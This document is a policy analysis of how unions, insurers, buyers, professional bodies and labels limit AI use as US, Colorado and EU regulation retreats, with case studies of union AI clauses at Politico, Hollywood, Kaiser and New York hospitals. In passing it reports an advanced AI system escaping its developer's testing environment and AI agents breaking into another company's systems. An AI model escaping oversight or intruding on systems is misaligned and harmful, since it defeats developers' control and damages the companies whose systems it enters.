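# How unions, insurers, buyers, professional bodies and labels limit the use of AI when governments regulate less

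## Where governments have pulled back on AI rules, and what other constraints remain

Governments usually control a technology through statutory mandates, which are duties that a legislature sets and a regulator or court enforces. With artificial intelligence (AI), these duties fall on developers, the organisations that train or sell AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them in their own work or services.

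Much of what limits AI in practice comes from sources other than AI laws. A nurses' union can bargain over the software used on its wards. An insurer can refuse to cover losses that a chatbot causes. A city can decline to buy from a company that will not share its test results, and a state bar can discipline a lawyer who files citations that a chatbot made up. Each of these is a lever, meaning a way to change how people build or use AI that does not rely on a statute about AI.

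Unions, insurers, buyers, professional bodies and labels now matter more as limits on AI use because, between 2025 and 2026, the US federal government, the state of Colorado and the European Union all dropped, weakened or postponed AI rules. How much these other limits matter depends on how far governments actually pulled back.

### The retreat

Congress has never passed a general AI law. Binding American rules have come mostly from the states, and the federal retreat has largely been an attempt to stop the states from making them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Technology companies want preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the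 federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The Senate had already rejected a sweeping form of preemption on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job was to challenge these laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states on that list were to lose part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider whether to limit their own grants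 to states that passed no such law or promised not to enforce the one they had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". As an example of a bad law, Trump cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results.

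On 20 March 2026, the White House released a National Policy Framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats the framework as a direct follow-up to the December order. The framework's recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

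Colorado actually repealed its AI rules. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state statute on AI, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without any of those duties. The new law mostly provides for notice and appeal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027 a deployer must tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about, say, their job, loan, insurance or health care. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it, and they can ask for a review by a person with the power to overturn it, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the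 attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030 the attorney general must also give offenders 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains.

The executive order probably did not cause this result. Polis had called the 2024 Act too complex on the day he signed it, and industry had lobbied against it ever since. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, as did the Justice Department. The state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcing it while xAI's case went on. The legislature rewrote the Act before any court had ruled, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

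That July, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft of its statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026). Colorado had repealed that law seven weeks earlier, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it as "since-revised".

The EU has postponed most of its strictest AI rules without repealing them. Its AI Act of 2024 places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline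 for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the postponement only gained the EU time.

### What did not retreat

Apart from Colorado's, none of the American measures changed a law. An executive order binds federal agencies. The president can use one to send lawyers to court or withhold money, but a state AI law stays in force until Congress or a judge displaces it. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this objection at every step, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) collects his replies. The digital rights group EFF (2026) likewise told the FTC that it cannot preempt state laws that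 Congress has not displaced. The administration answers that courts can strike these laws down without a new statute because the laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. That is a respectable argument, and a judge might accept it for some laws. At the end of November 2026, though, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the argument would yield a ruling before Congress acted.

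States have meanwhile continued to pass AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026, though the technology industry had asked in writing for a veto. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

Enforcement under older law has also increased. The FTC proposes to override state AI laws, but it is also using its general powers against AI companies. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into another company's systems in July. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026), in *California sues OpenAI*.

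The EU kept most of its timetable. The AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, though older systems that generate content got four more months to meet one labelling duty. The amending regulation also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists as the ninth banned practice.

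Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They cannot legislate alone, because any bill has to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Londono (2026) makes this point in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, which argues for a modest law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading candidate for a federal AI law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. That draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate their use. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor under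 state legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The central dispute is whether a federal rule would be a ceiling or a floor for state rules, to use Carson's metaphor. Suppose Congress gave developers three days to report a serious incident. A state could still require a report within one day if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A floor would override only laxer state rules.

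Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), their duties would grow with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Among other things, states could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, regulate deployers and users, protect minors, and control their own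 purchasing.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that replaces the ban in section 9(b) with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Somebody would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and that is not obvious when, for instance, one requires faster reports and another fuller ones.

The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. By 29 November, Trahan had still not released the full new text. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January unless the House and Senate act within weeks.

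For the levers, the savings clauses count for more than the bill's prospects. Even the stricter July version would leave state purchasing and generally applicable law alone. Trump's December order contains a similar exception: his advisers may not recommend a federal law that preempts state procurement of AI. (The exception limits only that recommendation. It does not restrain the litigation task force.)

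### The five levers

Union contracts can limit how employers use AI in daily work. A collective agreement, which is a contract between a union and an employer covering a group of workers, can require notice before management introduces an AI system or forbid some uses. Disputes over its meaning usually go to arbitration, where a neutral person accepted by both sides makes a binding decision.

Insurers influence the use of AI through the price and wording of their policies. They can add an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from a policy, or sell affirmative cover, which expressly promises to pay for those losses.

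Purchasing conditions are terms that a buyer sets for a purchase, such as an audit or a right to see error reports. Suppliers also set terms, through usage policies that list what customers may not do with their AI. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over such limits.

Professional bodies license or discipline lawyers, doctors and engineers, and can suspend or expel those whose work falls below standard. Members who rely on AI are as responsible for the result as if they had done all the work themselves.

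Labels and ratings show buyers whether a product contains AI-made material or has passed some test, so they can choose accordingly. A boycott works only if enough customers refuse to buy.

Government software purchases belong on this list, even though a government is not a private party, because a contract condition is not a regulation. It binds only the supplier that signs it, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. With a customer as large as a defence ministry, declining may cost so much that the condition has nearly the same effect as a regulation.

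The other levers also depend on the state, because each relies on law much older than AI. Labour law requires employers to bargain and makes the resulting agreements enforceable, and contract law makes insurance policies and purchase terms enforceable. Without tort law, which provides compensation for harm, a careless deployer would have little liability to insure. Licensing statutes give many professional bodies their power to stop someone practising, and consumer protection law makes false labels punishable. Legislators can therefore strengthen or weaken a lever without mentioning it. Colorado's new law does some of this by voiding certain contract terms that would shift a developer's own liability for discrimination onto a deployer, or the reverse, which changes what the two can bargain over.

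### Three tests, and a hospital

Each constraint can be judged by its reach, enforceability and safety relevance. Reach is the share of AI developers, users or uses that the constraint affects. Enforceability covers whether anyone can detect a breach, who can act on it, and what penalty follows. Safety relevance is how much the constraint reduces the chance of harm to the public, as distinct from protecting jobs or pay. A constraint often does well on one criterion and poorly on another. For example, a union can win and fully enforce a clause that does nothing for anyone outside the workplace.

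For now, AI statutes barely apply to a hospital that buys an AI triage tool, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Colorado's law largely exempts organisations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and most of its duties do not extend to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Health-care providers there only have to give general notice that they use such technology. The EU classes emergency triage as high-risk, but the duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 if the tool counts as part of a regulated device.

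If the nurses have a union, their contract covers them but not staff at other hospitals. The contract is fairly easy to enforce, because nurses use the tool every shift and will notice if management breaks its promises about it. What patients gain depends on the wording. A right to overrule the tool's ranking without fear of discipline protects them directly, while a guarantee of retraining for displaced staff mostly does not.

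A hospital's liability insurer may cover dozens of other hospitals, so one question on its renewal form can reach many of them. The insurer can charge more or refuse a claim, but it will often learn of bad practice only after a patient has been harmed. Excluding an AI tool from coverage might push the hospital to check the tool more carefully, or it might just leave the hospital with a bill it cannot pay.

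A hospital's purchase contract for AI software can include the most specific safety terms, such as requiring the vendor to provide test results on patients like the hospital's own and to warn it before each software update. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Usually only the hospital can sue if the vendor breaks them, so they protect no one if its managers forget about them.

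Licensing boards have authority over every doctor and nurse in the state, unionised or not, but not over the software vendor. They also tend to act only after something has gone wrong and someone has complained. A nurse who trusted the software's low ranking of a patient and missed sepsis could face the board alone, so nurses have a strong reason to double-check the software when they have time.

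A label has the least effect, because patients arriving by ambulance don't compare ratings. It could still help the hospital's purchasing staff choose between two vendors, and so affect AI use through the contract.

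## How union contracts limit the use of AI

A union can limit its employer's use of AI by relying on the employer's general legal duty to negotiate or by getting specific promises about AI into its contract. Most of the recent union victories over AI rest on such promises, because the legal duty is weaker than it sounds.

### When an employer has to bargain

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers. Once a group of workers (a "bargaining unit") has chosen a union, the employer must negotiate with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Labour lawyers call these topics "mandatory subjects of bargaining". The employer may refuse to discuss most other things, such as which products to sell.

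AI can fall on either side of that line. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, a guide from the main union of American journalists, counts the use of AI to do a unit's work as a mandatory subject. A publisher that wants software to write the articles its reporters now write would therefore have to bargain first. The union's case is much harder to make if the publisher launches an AI product that changes nobody's job. Employers can also cite a 1981 Supreme Court decision that let a company close part of its business without bargaining over the closure, though it still had to bargain over what happened to the workers. By the same reasoning, management could choose its AI tools without bargaining and negotiate only over severance and retraining.

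Even where the duty applies, the employer doesn't have to agree to anything. If honest negotiations reach a deadlock, it can impose its last offer. The union may have given up its right to bargain over technology in a management-rights clause, a common term that leaves decisions about equipment and methods to the employer. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, has changed its view more than once since 2019 on how explicit such a clause must be. Unions have to bring complaints under the Act to this agency, which was underfunded and understaffed even before President Trump's shake-ups, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*.

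A contract clause avoids most of these problems. It settles in advance what the employer owes, and the union can usually enforce it without going to the agency.

### How a clause gets into a contract, and how a union enforces it

Unions negotiate AI terms the same way they negotiate pay. Members set their demands, a union committee bargains with management, and the members vote on the result. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Members whose union had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause on automated management or surveillance, as were members whose union had invited them to bargaining sessions. Both links held after he adjusted for sector and union, but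 they may not be causal, since a union that prepares to strike may be better organised in other ways.

A strike threat is strongest when a contract is about to expire, because most contracts bar strikes while they run. In exchange for several years of uninterrupted work, the employer lets an arbitrator settle disputes that it could otherwise decide itself. The Supreme Court described this exchange in 1957, and in 1962 it held that a union that has agreed to binding arbitration of a dispute may not strike over it, even if the contract doesn't mention strikes. Workers who strike anyway usually lose their legal protection, and the employer can dismiss them.

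Negotiators therefore have to anticipate years of technical change. Hollywood writers signed an agreement in 2026 that runs until May 2030, and the actors' agreement runs until the end of June 2030. If the studios find a use for AI in 2027 that neither contract covers, the unions can ask for talks but will probably have to wait three years to strike over it. Some contracts in other industries reduce this problem with a clause that reopens bargaining on one topic partway through the term.

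If the employer breaks a clause, the union files a written complaint, called a grievance. Managers at one or more levels answer it. If their answers don't satisfy the union, the union (rarely the individual worker) decides whether to pay for arbitration. The arbitrator hears evidence and issues a written decision, called an award. Courts will enforce the award, and since 1960 the Supreme Court has told them not to substitute their own reading of the contract for the arbitrator's. The arbitrator can't add protections that the parties left out, so the outcome depends largely on the clause's wording.

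### What the clauses demand

Advance notice is the mildest demand and seems to be the most common. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 23% of union members said their employer had to notify workers before it introduced electronic monitoring or automated tracking. Unions at Microsoft have contracts that entitle them to notice when AI affects their members' work, according to *It's in Your Contract*, by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the NewsGuild's parent union. Notice alone doesn't stop an employer from using a tool, but it gives the union a chance to object.

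A contract can go further by requiring consultation. Technology staff at the New York Times struck for eight days before winning a contract that set up a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks. Since its task is discussion, management can go ahead with its plans even if the union objects.

Clauses on human review control how people use AI. At the New Republic magazine, staff may use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as the primary means of creating that work. Some contracts also require labels. Ziff Davis, which owns several technology and entertainment sites, must mark certain material as "AI-Generated Content" if it appears in the same publication as union members' bylined work.

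No-replacement clauses protect jobs directly. The New Republic may not use AI to lay people off, fill vacancies or cut the pay of workers the union represents. If an employer won't accept a ban, a union may settle for payments to workers who lose their jobs. The Las Vegas casino workers' contract of late 2023 gives a worker $2,000 for each year of service if "technology or AI" eliminates the job, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. This compensates the worker, but an employer with enough to gain from automation will pay it and eliminate the job anyway.

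Actors' contracts have the most developed clauses on consent and pay for digital copies, because studios can copy and reuse an actor's face and voice. Under the actors' 2026 contract, producers need an "articulable business reason" before they ask to scan a performer, although they don't have to volunteer the reason.

A right to audit the system would let the union or its expert test how a tool works and whether its decisions are accurate. Contracts more often grant parts of this right. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 18% of members reported a right to an explanation of how their employer would use tracking data, and 12% a right to correct it. In Canada, the public employees' union CUPE advises its locals to demand a full explanation of any decision an AI system makes about a worker. A stronger right might resemble one in the 2026 contract of the WGA, the Hollywood writers' union, which funds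 audits of the studios' residual payments, the money writers receive when their work is reused.

### The Politico arbitration

A dispute at the news company Politico tested an AI clause from breach to remedy. The PEN Guild, which represents more than 200 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a union press release, Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would "substantively materially impact job duties" or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

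In August 2024 Politico used AI to write live summaries of the Democratic National Convention and ran them near the top of its home page. The union said nobody edited the summaries or corrected their factual errors. Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate. It also offered subscribers to its paid policy service a tool called Capitol AI Report-Builder, which produced 500-word reports that cited the work of Politico's journalists. No editor checked these reports either. Politico had given the union no notice of either product.

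The union began filing grievances that August and went to arbitration when management didn't resolve them. According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, which is openly hostile to the company, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz had argued that AI should not have to meet journalists' ethical standards because programmers had created it. Under that argument, the clause would have had little effect, since programmers make all such tools.

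On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union on notice, bargaining and human oversight. In the line that drew the most attention, he wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The ruling rests on promises that Politico had signed, and he could not have punished the same errors at a publisher that had made none. The union called the award a precedent for the whole industry. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

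The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy, and in 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Politico had accepted the ruling without giving up on AI. Its chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and that "we must adapt quickly", according to a statement reproduced in Ponsford (2025), *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

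The breach was easy to detect because the errors were on Politico's home page, and the penalty was severe because Politico lost both products. But fifteen months passed between the first grievance and the award, and subscribers apparently still had access to Report-Builder when the company agreed to close it. The clause also helped the public, since it covered accuracy as well as jobs. But readers could not enforce it themselves, and they could not have objected if the union had dropped the case in exchange for a pay rise.

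### Hollywood and the video game strike

Hollywood's unions put terms on AI into their contracts before most other unions did. In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days, and their settlement included terms on AI (DLA Piper, 2023). Under those terms, AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio cannot require writers to use it and must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. These terms protect writers' credit and pay, which depend on who wrote what. A studio may still use AI to generate ideas.

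The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023. It won consent requirements for digital replicas, which are copies of a particular performer. It also won a right to notice and bargaining before a producer used a "synthetic performer", an AI-made character that looks like a real person but isn't a copy of anyone. Some terms had gaps. For example, producers could use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without the actor's consent.

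The 2026 agreement closed several of these gaps, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers will need consent to dub with a replica on productions that start filming from July 2027. A producer that uses a replica it didn't make must now pay the actor at least the daily minimum rate; the 2023 contract had left the price to negotiation. The agreement also sets a limit unrelated to jobs or pay, barring producers from using a minor's replica in nude or simulated sexual scenes.

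Another new term protects strikes. A studio with replicas of its cast could in principle keep filming while the actors picketed, so the contract bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the actor could refuse the work and the use needs consent.

The producers stated that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value by comparison with what a digital replica of a real actor could do. This standard is vague, and a producer could surely find some added value in a performer that costs less or is easier to control. But the remedy makes the term stronger than its wording suggests. If a producer breaks it, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what a human would have earned for the role, so a studio cannot count on a breach costing no more than hiring an actor.

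The writers kept their 2023 protections in their 2026 contract and added one on training data. A studio that licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot veto the deal. The actors got a similar term. More than 90% of voting members in each union approved the new agreements, and neither union struck this time.

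Video game performers struck for 320 days, mainly over AI, before ratifying a new agreement in July 2025 with 95% in favour. Their separate contract covers voice acting, motion capture and stunts at companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* reports that companies must now get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they use them. The agreement also sets minimum rates for replicas, according to the International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*. Performers received an immediate pay rise of 15.17%.

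These contracts are easy to enforce in one respect, because performers will usually notice if their face appears in a film they did not work on. Misuse in an AI training set is much harder to spot, which may be why the unions asked for written notice of licences.

### Reuters and the Ontario hospitals

A union can also win AI terms without striking. Journalists at Reuters bargained for a year and then voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to authorise a strike. On 7 December they reached a tentative three-year contract with raises of 12% and new limits on AI (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract*). Members still have to ratify it. The strike vote presumably helped, but the dispute also concerned pay and protections for workers on visas, so it is hard to know how much the company conceded because of AI.

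Hospital staff in Ontario cannot threaten to strike, because provincial law bars them from striking and sends deadlocked negotiations to interest arbitration, in which arbitrators write the terms of the new contract. (The Politico arbitrator interpreted an existing contract.) The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked a three-member board to make hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI, but the board refused on 17 August 2026. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), the board saw no need to change the contract's article on technological change because it considered the wording already broad enough to cover AI.

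OPSEU lost the clause but may still have the protection. If a hospital brings in AI without following the technology article, the union can cite the board's reading of that article against the hospital. But the loss may matter in practice, because older technology clauses often apply only when a change is large enough to affect jobs. A duty to give notice of any expected use of AI would also cover a tool that changes how staff assess patients without cutting jobs.

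Interest arbitrators in Ontario generally try to reproduce the contract the two sides would have negotiated freely, so they are slow to grant a new kind of clause. This suggests that unions need to win AI terms in bargaining first. Once several hospitals have agreed to give notice about AI, an arbitrator can more easily extend that requirement to the rest.

### How many workers the clauses cover

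Few American workers have any of these protections. In 2024 unions represented about 11% of wage and salary workers, or some 16 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Almost a third of public employees belonged to a union, but only about 6% of private-sector workers did. Representation is especially low in computer and financial occupations, as Allwork.Space points out, even though these are among the most exposed to AI.

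No one has counted how many American contracts contain AI clauses. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, maintain a large collection of contract language on technology, but it doesn't measure how common such language is. The best available substitute is Hertel-Fernandez's survey, in which 38% of union members reported at least one clause on automated management or surveillance. Multiplying that figure by the share of workers who belong to unions gives about 4% of the American workforce.

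That figure needs caution because it rests on members' beliefs about their contracts, and 42% didn't know whether theirs had such a clause. Members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported these clauses more often than members with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (51% against 36%), so many of the clauses probably deal with cameras and tracking rather than generative AI. In an appendix, Equitable Growth puts the share reporting a clause at 54.5% for members of the service employees' union SEIU and 17.9% for teachers in the National Education Association, though some unions had fewer than 60 respondents. Workers in transport, warehousing and retail reported heavy monitoring, but union members in those sectors weren't the most likely to report protection from it.

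The clearest count of union contracts with AI language comes from journalism, where NewsGuild units have ratified 58, up from just over two dozen in an earlier tally. But only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022. Some of the contracts cover very few people, such as the staff of a single podcast, "Snap Judgment", who negotiated limits on the transfer of their work to AI models.

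### What employers object to

Employers most often object that AI changes too fast for contracts. In a dispute at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, the union wanted members to be able to refuse an AI tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow their work or break the company's ethics rules. A ProPublica spokesperson said the difficulty was AI's rapid advance, according to Poynter, a journalism institute. Politico's leaders made a related argument about competition, saying that new AI products and big technology platforms were already changing how readers found news.

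The objection is strongest against clauses that ban particular uses. A rule based on the errors of a 2024 model may block a much better tool in 2028, and the union has little reason to give it up. The objection is weaker against notice and review clauses, which apply to whichever tool the employer picks. These clauses still cause delays, since a supplier may update its model more than once within a 60-day notice period. A union and an employer could exempt small updates, if they can agree on what counts as small.

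Some employers object more fundamentally that management should decide what to produce and how. ProPublica's union, in effect, wanted individual reporters to have a limited veto. That veto seems useful to readers, because reporters are well placed to notice a bad summary of their own work. The drawback for employers is that any employee who dislikes AI could delay its use. The union's good-faith condition helps only if an arbitrator can tell an honest concern from simple reluctance.

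### Bargaining for a whole sector

American unions mostly negotiate with one employer at a time, so an employer that accepts strict AI limits may worry that non-union rivals will undercut it. Sectoral bargaining would set minimum terms for a whole industry, including companies whose workers have no union. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that sectoral bargaining can help where union membership alone isn't enough. In France, only about a tenth of workers belong to a union, but the government extends industry agreements so widely that they cover nearly all private-sector employees.

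Hollywood comes closest to industry-wide bargaining in the United States. The studios bargain through one association, so a rule on digital replicas binds all its members. But this depends on studios that are willing to negotiate together and unions strong enough to shut down production, and few other American industries have either.

When a union bargains for many workplaces at once, a defeat also applies to all of them. The Ontario award set terms for 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, so one refusal denied the notice clause to every one of those employees. With separate contracts, OPSEU might have won the clause at a few hospitals and used those contracts as examples elsewhere. An industry-wide rule may also suit some workplaces badly, since a large hospital can assess a new tool far more easily than a small clinic.

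Employers in the United States can already choose to bargain together, but requiring them to do so across a sector would take new legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* also calls for legislation, including the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form unions and penalise employers who break labour law. Unions can win AI clauses without an AI law, but extending those clauses to most workers would require Congress to pass a labour law.

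## Union disputes in which public safety was at issue

Hospitals are a good place to test whether a union's power over AI helps anyone besides its members, because a faulty tool can injure a patient and a nurse is often the first to notice. But nurses' safety claims need checking, because they may also distrust the software for cutting jobs or tracking how fast they work.

### The Kaiser agreement

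Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, employs more than 240,000 people. On 22 August 2025 its negotiators agreed on terms for the use of AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, call this the first comprehensive effort by a major health-care employer to involve workers in every phase of decisions about AI.

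The three researchers sat in on the talks. Seventeen people from each side met six times, for two or three days each time, and argued most about timing. The unions wanted a say from the "inception" of a project, when managers first decide what problem they want technology to solve. Management replied that Kaiser's regions and departments buy technology separately and that some purchases are confidential. One manager added that the word "inception" would invite grievances, because nobody could say exactly when an idea began. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and management said compiling one might not be feasible.

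The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), creates a task force of five union and five management members. Kaiser is to share its plans for AI projects that affect two or more of its regional markets, but the text sets no deadline. Smaller projects are still handled through local notice and bargaining. The firmest requirement is that Kaiser inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI that will monitor productivity or performance.

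Either side can raise objections at the task force, including those about AI in hiring or discipline. The task force can only make recommendations, so the unions cannot use it to stop a project. If Kaiser fails to give notice of a monitoring tool, the union has to use the dispute procedure in its local contract.

Under the agreement, AI should complement clinical judgment "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", which is the wording most relevant to patients. The unions had wanted to protect staff who override an AI recommendation. Management considered this unnecessary for licensed staff, since the law already holds them responsible for their decisions, but many Alliance members have no licence. The compromise covers "professional practice" as well as clinical judgment, though "as appropriate" leaves much open to dispute. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the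 agreement's statement of values sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. They are not hostile observers, since Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers before the talks, and both could comment on a draft of the report.

These AI terms were already settled when the Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025 and when one of them, UNAC/UHCP, struck for four weeks in early 2026. The main dispute was over pay. Kaiser then abandoned national bargaining with the Alliance but still agreed to attach the AI terms to each local contract. By April 2026, members had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026).

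The California Nurses Association (CNA), which bargains for 25,000 Kaiser nurses and is not part of the Alliance, already has a right to notice. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports the union's complaint that Kaiser sometimes doesn't give that notice. The CNA therefore asks members to report any new tool they see. It has stopped a pilot that would have had cameras replace the nurses who sit with confused patients. In 2024 nurses also petitioned against software that rated the empathy and tone of voice of those who answer medical advice calls. Kaiser ended that test in November 2024 but told the union it might bring the software back.

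Evidence that these tools harmed patients is thin. Nurses told The Markup that managers criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes, and one said she had held back from comforting a woman with a terminal diagnosis. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess staff. A records request to the state regulator found no patient complaints about call times, but a patient who got too little advice may never learn what the nurse left out. Kaiser nurses struck for one day over AI in March 2026, and the CNA began negotiating a new contract that July.

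### The New York nurses' strike

On 12 January 2026 nurses walked out at three New York hospital groups, NewYork-Presbyterian, Mount Sinai and Montefiore. Almost 15,000 took part in the strike, the largest by nurses in the city's history, according to Prism's *NYC nurses strike sees wins, but some nurses say contracts fall short* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that about 10,500 of them, at Mount Sinai and Montefiore, ratified new contracts on 11 February. The rest stayed on strike until later that month.

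The nurses also wanted more staff, better protection from violence, higher pay and secure health benefits, so it is impossible to say how much of the strike was about AI. *After 41 days historic nurse strike ends*, a statement by the New York State Nurses Association, lists safeguards against AI among the gains and says they are the first in these contracts. It doesn't quote the safeguards, which could mean a veto or merely a committee, and the difference matters greatly to patients.

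Nurses at eight of the city's safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, won contract language on AI without striking. According to NYSNA, their employers settled days before the deadline because they could not afford a walkout. In all, the new contracts cover more than 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals. No one has yet published results on whether the AI clauses have changed what happens to patients.

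### Driverless trucks in California

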